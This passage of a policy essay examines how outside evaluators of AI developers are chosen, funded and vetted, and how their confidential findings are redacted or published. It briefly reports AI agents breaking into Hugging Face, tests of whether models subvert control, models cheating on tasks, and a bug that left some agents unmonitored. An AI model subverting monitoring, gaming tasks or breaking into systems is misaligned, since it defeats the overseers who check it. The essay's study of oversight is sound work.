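Gyges also objects to METR's financial ties to developers, who let it use for free the models they sell. Another objection concerns METR's donors. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of non-profit work on AI, and Gyges reports that its main backers have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but notes that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND,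 a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

The remaining objections concern size and power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also dismiss METR at any time, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

METR does not appear to have replied to Gyges directly. One answer is that METR has not presented itself as a regulator, and that it disclaimed even the role of auditor in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. This is a good defence of METR, but not of Amodei's comparison.

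METR's record is better evidence that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026 and complained about the company's redactions in November. But METR admits to holding back some criticism of companies, and an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic might have held back less.

The October terms seem to weaken some of the objections. METR now has an enforceable contract and can publish without Anthropic's approval, neither of which Gyges knew about in September. But METR still has no power to compel Anthropic, as it found when Anthropic dropped the check on computing power. Gyges is also right about size, because two or three people can examine one question in eleven weeks but can't supervise a company.

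Free use of models is a substantial benefit to METR, as the theft of $600,000 of its credits showed. METR would need much larger donations to pay for this itself, and many of its donors belong to the circle that funds AI safety generally. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced this pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three.

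Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Most people would trust a safety review of an oil company less if the company's investors had funded the reviewers through a charity, but they would also want to know who else could have done the work. People who can judge Anthropic's training methods have usually learned about them at an AI company or in a field funded by charities that AI investors support. Rejecting everyone with such ties would leave very few reviewers skilled enough to find faults.

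Gyges sensibly proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost little compared with the assessments, and it would show whether the people with close ties to Anthropic are the ones who assess Anthropic, which METR's general disclosure does not show.

### Who should choose

Developers know which skills an evaluation needs, and they can admit someone within weeks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a supplement to its members' own work, for use "where appropriate". A company that holds this view will tend to look for evaluators who fit its plans. It can also reject evaluators whose last assessment was harsh, without giving a reason.

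A regulator has less to gain from a lenient report. But European regulators had apparently approved nobody under the Digital Services Act by September 2026, while Anthropic let METR's team in about a month after promising to. A regulator may also lack the expertise to tell a good evaluator from a bad one, which the European Commission is trying to address with its proposed scoring system.

Courts don't have to find a neutral expert, because each side picks its own and the other side can object. Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert who would look hard for errors in TrueAllele, and nobody minded that he was on their side, because the prosecution had its own expert to answer him. An AI audit could work the same way, with a critic of the developer reading the same evidence as the main evaluator. The developer would strongly object, but a strict order limiting what the critic could disclose would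 address its legitimate concerns.

The remaining possibility is a body that belongs to neither the developers nor the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one that would accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* is modelled on TÜV, the German inspection associations that began with steam boilers. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme overseen by an "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that has regulated American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The auditor of auditors could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

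Accrediting evaluators is not enough if the developer still chooses and pays them. TÜV Süd, a German inspection company hired by the mine's owner, declared a Brazilian mining dam stable a few months before it collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people. TÜV Süd has denied legal responsibility. An independent body for AI should therefore assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a common fund. A developer could object to a particular person if it gave reasons, as it can under the AI Act. The main difficulty is that no such fund exists. If developers have to pay into it, they will want a say in how it is run.

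### How much risk six outsiders add

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, as developers often object, but the increase may be small. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, and each has a 0.01% chance of leaking a secret in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

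Now add six outsiders, each with a 0.5% chance, which is fifty times an employee's:

1 − (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ × 0.995⁶) ≈ 28%

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Without outsiders | With outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25.9% | 28.1% |
| Outsiders are as careful as employees (0.01% each) | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Outsiders are much less careful (5% each) | 25.9% | 45.5% |
| Sixty outsiders instead of six | 25.9% | 45.2% |
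| Only 30 employees know the secret | 0.3% | 3.3% |

The last row is the developers' best argument. The whole staff may know the date of a product launch, but perhaps 30 people know a new training method. For that secret, the same six outsiders make a leak about eleven times as likely. A developer that compares the number of evaluators with its total headcount will therefore underestimate the risk to its most valuable information.

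Leaks are also correlated. If all six outsiders store their notes on one server, a single break-in exposes everything they have seen. In the extreme case, where either all six leak or none does, the chance of a leak from the group falls from 3% to 0.5%, but the leak is much larger. An evaluator that works for several developers could expose all of their information at once. Interviews and background checks do little about this because they don't test the server's security.

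Employees can be a danger too. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that its models' weights had been accessed, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. We can't estimate how often employees leak from one accusation, but a company that hires thousands of people already accepts some risk of this kind.

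Whether to accept the added risk depends on how much a leak would cost and how much harm the audit might prevent. The six outsiders add 0.03 expected leaks a year (6 × 0.5%). If a leak costs $100 million on average, the extra expected loss is $3 million. If the audit has a 2% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise do $1 billion of harm, its expected benefit is $20 million. It would break even at a 0.3% chance.

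For a secret worth $10 billion, such as the weights of a leading model, the extra expected loss would be $300 million, and the same audit would not be worth it. That is a good reason to have evaluators run tests on the developer's servers instead of giving them a copy of the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing them a memo about failed alerts.

The developer bears most of the loss when a rival learns its methods, while the benefits of an audit go largely to the public. A developer that considered only its own gains and losses could therefore refuse an audit that was well worth doing. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the developer, even if it estimates the risk honestly.

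### Matching the checks to the secret

It makes little sense to vet everyone in the same way, since a leaked memo and leaked weights do very different damage. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper from a British defence institute that Google supported, includes a matrix of access and risk and calls for common tiers of access. A similar rule could base the checks on the harm a leak would do.

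| Information | Main danger | Who could see it | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals and failure rates, such as the share of alerts that reached parents | Embarrassment | Anyone, including journalists | None; publish it |
| Internal test reports and incident records, without details that help attackers | Some use to rivals | Researchers and civil society groups anywhere | Approved project, declared conflicts, duty of confidence |
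| Users' conversations | Loss of privacy | Trained researchers, with or without a university post | Secure room, names removed, results checked, personal penalties |
| Details of how safeguards work | Attacks on the public | Security specialists | Background check and locked devices |
| Training methods, unreleased models and access to weights | Large gains for rivals or thieves | A few named evaluators | No shares, no current work for a rival, a cooling-off period, and the developer's own machines |

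Under this rule, a small group in Kenya could read the report on a failed safety test without passing the checks required of someone who handles model weights. A consultancy that sells a developer's models could still help test the developer's defences against hackers, but could not lead the audit.

The rule fails if the developer decides which row a document belongs in, because the developer could classify every awkward report as a training secret. SecureBio partly addresses this problem for dangerous biological information by using a set list or consulting academics, civil society and governments to decide what to withhold. An outside referee could settle disputes about other documents in a similar way, but someone would first have to show the referee the documents.

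Documents that are harmless individually can reveal a valuable secret when combined, just as answers to queries can. To prevent this, a person clearing a tenth incident report for wide reading would have to remember what was in the other nine.

The rule also doesn't suit embedded evaluators, who need to browse and can't know in advance which row the next document will fall into. They have to pass the strictest checks before they start, so journalists, small groups and most researchers abroad will seldom qualify. The few people with the right skills are also the most likely to have worked for a developer or to have friends there. If the checks exclude them too, there may be nobody left. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer go without a qualified evaluator if it searches properly and finds none.

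## What the public can conclude from evidence it cannot see

Choosing evaluators carefully gives the public better reasons to trust them, but people who can't see the evidence still have to trust someone. When METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a reader who doubted the figure couldn't use the redacted evidence to work out a better one. Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does, but everyone else would still understand those systems less well than the evaluators.

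Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the problem in its title. A reader learns nothing about whether a model is safe from knowing that METR's staff had company laptops and could interview researchers. Access makes an evaluator's verdict more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on the evaluator.

### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a safeguard works. An evaluator then reads the confidential test results and announces that it does. How far this should reassure the reader depends on how often the evaluator would approve a safeguard that had failed. If a is the chance of approving a working safeguard and f is the chance of approving a failed one, then:

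P(works, given approval) = 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2f)

The table uses made-up numbers, with a at 95%.

| Evaluator | Chance of approving a failed safeguard (f) | Reader's confidence after approval | Reader's confidence after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 97% | 18% |
| Lenient | 70% | 84% | 40% |

Approval from the lenient evaluator hardly changes the reader's confidence, but an unfavorable report halves it. Someone who suspects METR of being too friendly with Anthropic should therefore give little weight to METR's agreement that risks were low, and much more to its May 2026 finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

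Readers don't know f, however. They could estimate it by checking an evaluator's past verdicts against the evidence, but not if the evidence is secret. Sometimes a safeguard that passed an assessment later fails in public, and readers learn that the evaluator was lenient only after the failure has caused harm.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that outside evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement.

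Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should spend less time checking claims and more time generating evidence, as scientists do when they test hypotheses. Cotra expects three benefits from publishing that evidence.

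Companies would learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to exchange details in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports. These reports seldom give enough detail for another company to copy a safety method and test whether it works.

Scientists outside the companies could also help set safety standards, but they currently know too little about what happens inside. They would gain much less than employees from faster progress but suffer as much as anyone from a loss of control over AI, so they would probably accept different trade-offs between safety and speed.

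Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can more easily tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. This is the most important benefit for the general public. Most people will never read a 300-page report, but they are better off if a sceptical expert can read it.

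The first benefit is harder to separate from the harm that companies fear. A training method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model safer and the product better, so a competitor that copied it would gain both advantages.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face described its methods but omitted its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can.

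According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Anthropic used a similar right to remove most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of its research speed. The subject may explain the difference, since the public already knew about the break-in, while developers compete on research speed. Readers can't tell how much a company actually removed just from knowing that it had a broad right to redact.

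The August report also disclosed its weaknesses. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers can use these details to decide which findings to doubt.

### Why companies want control

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

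The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators. This might prevent theft, but few engineers would admit to a safety problem in front of a colleague. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is reasonable for individuals, but if the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not be embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would be harder to compare the two.

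A separate source told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an estimate of how fast training methods are improving could help a rival plan its research, but it could also help the public judge how soon a dangerous model might arrive. No redaction could make the estimate useless to rivals while keeping it useful to the public.

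The companies' positions were still changing when the story appeared. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it approves new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. A new evaluator may well misunderstand something, but giving Anthropic a right to correct errors would address that without letting it block a report.

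OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. But the size of a cut is a poor guide to its importance. For example, Anthropic's admission that AI might have more than doubled its research speed took up less than a sentence.

If evaluators must publish more, developers may also show them fewer documents or not invite them at all. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that volunteers for an assessment takes on legal and reputational risks that other developers avoid by refusing. A court can also order a company to hand over documents written for a confidential review, as a federal judge did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

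This is a good argument against demanding full publication from developers who volunteer for an assessment, but it is weaker where the law requires one. Illinois, for example, now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its AI safety law, SB 315, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer there can't avoid scrutiny by declining to take part, although its staff could still put less in writing.

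### The publication rules compared

The table covers the main schemes in which an outsider examines confidential material, and California's law on developers' own reports. A dash means there is no known rule on that point.

| Scheme | Who decides what to withhold | Grounds | Time limit | Can anyone describe what is missing? | Who else can read the full material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order (New Jersey) | Judge | Trade secret or otherwise confidential | – | Only as the order allows | The judge and people named in the order |
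| Digital Services Act | Researchers publish without the platform's approval; the regulator sets the terms of access | Data protection and any agreed confidentiality terms | Researchers must publish within a "reasonable period" | – | Another team that wins its own access |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | "Necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | – | The developer must describe and justify each redaction | No official has an express right to |
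| FRONTIER Act: verifiers' reports (bill) | Developer; a federal official if an attorney general objects | Similar to California's, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The official rules within 30 days | The verifier must report limits on its access | Commerce Department |
| METR's August report on OpenAI and November report on Anthropic | Developer | Almost any non-public information | – | METR can say whether redactions affect its findings | – |
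| Anthropic's October terms | Anthropic | Defined categories | – | Yes, and the evaluator can say whether a redaction was justified | – |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI makes requests; no named referee | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI makes requests; disputes can go to its executives and a board committee | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | – | Transluce can say whether its conclusions were affected | The board committee |

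The companies' newer terms allow redaction on narrower grounds, but this doesn't help much if the company decides what those grounds cover. Amodei's essay proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. An unfavourable finding about a product is often commercially sensitive too, so a developer could still redact it on that ground.

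Among these schemes, only the FRONTIER Act would set a deadline for settling disputes over redactions. In a voluntary assessment, a developer can keep disputing a redaction until the findings are out of date.

Charnock and colleagues think developers and evaluators should settle how to handle publication before an embedded assessment begins, along with six other questions: what evaluators can examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when assessments take place, what contract terms apply, and who hears about serious problems.

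A developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results, and then even a completely unredacted report will give too favorable an impression. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which the developer would have a narrow right to redact, but they don't say who would settle disputes over what that right covers.

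### Redaction statements

A redaction statement like METR's is the easiest remedy. It offers some protection against a secretive developer but little against an evaluator's mistakes, because an evaluator who has misunderstood the evidence may also misjudge which parts of it matter.

Evaluators could make these statements more useful by writing one for each claim instead of one for the whole report. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI would suit this because it is organised around four claims. Suppose Apollo published the evidence that strong tests do not make the models subvert control, but had to redact the evidence that the models never attempted to subvert control during internal use. Readers could then rely more on the first claim than on the second. OpenAI has written that the most useful reports state which claim a test was meant to address.

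The drawback, which Cotra identified, is that attaching a statement to each of a company's claims won't make any vague claims clearer. Evaluators would also need a section for findings that no claim covers, with its own redaction statement.

An evaluator can also refuse to put its name to a misleading report. Apollo Research has a policy of declining work that would misrepresent its results. The threat of refusal is useful if the public already knows that the assessment is under way, because people will ask why no report appeared.

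### A neutral referee

A referee would read a disputed passage, hear from both sides, and decide whether to publish it. The referee could also order a partial release, such as publishing Anthropic's doubt about the factor of two but not the figures behind it.

Referees would need to work quickly. The Digital Services Act gives regulators 15 days to rule on a platform's objection to sharing data, and a similar limit would suit a quarterly report. Referees would also need to be able to judge whether a detail would help a competitor. The people best able to do that have often worked for a competitor, so referees would need the same checks for conflicts of interest as evaluators.

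A voluntary scheme could have a referee only if the developer agreed to one. Developers might refuse because they fear the referee would make a bad decision about a valuable secret. But a developer that redacts only what it has to would seldom lose a dispute, so readers could reasonably be more suspicious of one that refused.

A referee can't rule on evidence that the evaluator never saw. It also couldn't release Transluce's results about OpenAI's internal-only models unless OpenAI gave it the power to override the ban in their contract.

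### Several evaluators reading the same evidence

If one evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, two who work independently have a 9% chance of both missing it (0.3 × 0.3). But evaluators who trained at the same companies and use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. If they share each other's blind spots half the time, the chance is about 20%:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.195

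The second evaluator should therefore come from a different background. An economist who studies productivity, for example, might have noticed things in Anthropic's data on research speed that an AI researcher would miss.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked companies to let evaluators disagree publicly. This would be useful even if all the evidence stayed secret. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase in Anthropic's research speed. If two other teams had read the same evidence and estimated 30% and 50%, readers would know how uncertain the answer was.

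The four outside organisations in OpenAI's pilot don't provide this kind of check, because each is working on its own question. Adding more evaluators increases the risk of leaks. Apollo Research tries to share sensitive information with as few people as is practical, which is sensible for security but makes it harder to get a second opinion.

### Full reports for a regulator or legislature

An evaluator could also give its full report to a public authority. The public would still have to rely on the authority's judgment, but the authority's access would not depend on the developer's goodwill, and it might have the power to act.

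Charnock and colleagues propose doing this in stages. Evaluators would first report serious problems to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If the response was inadequate, they would go to the company's board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, they would send a largely unredacted report to the government. Charnock and colleagues concede that this last stage will be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

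METR's first embedded assessment, of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents in March 2026, seems to have had no formal procedure of this kind. METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR's report does not describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

Escalation is meant to get problems fixed, so the public may learn nothing from it. A parliamentary committee is better placed to inform people, because its members can question a company in public. If Anthropic grants Byrne's request to see METR's full assessment in confidence, MPs will be able to say little more than whether it reassured them. The public would still learn something from that, because the MPs answer to voters and don't need Anthropic to invite them back.

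Politicians have their own reasons to exaggerate or play down a risk, and most would need technical advice to interpret the evidence. A regulator with expert staff would be less likely to misread it, but might say less about it in public.

There should also be a way to report a danger when these routes fail. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to let individual evaluators break confidentiality to report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities, with protection from retaliation by the developer or their own employer.

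### Releasing the evidence later

Commercial secrets usually lose value as competitors catch up. If a training method lost half its value every six months, only a sixteenth would remain after two years. At that rate, in late 2028 Anthropic could publish much of what it removed from METR's November assessment and lose little commercially.

That would be far too late for anyone deciding now whether AI companies should slow down, but it would let outsiders check METR's judgement and so estimate how far to trust its next report. Evaluators would also have a strong reason to be careful if they knew experts would eventually read the evidence.

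Delayed release doesn't suit every kind of secret. A way around a safeguard may still work on newer models two years later, and users' conversations stay private however old they are. Each redaction would need its own release date or a reason for having none.

Existing schemes allow much shorter delays, and these apply to findings rather than to redacted evidence. For example, the 30 working days in the EU's Code of Practice give developers time to fix a flaw, but developers don't then have to release anything they have removed.

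An evaluator could conveniently publish redacted passages that no longer need to be secret in an appendix to each quarterly report. Someone would have to keep the originals until then, as California's law already requires developers to do. In a voluntary assessment, the developer and evaluator could leave a sealed copy with a third party, so that neither could change it before release.
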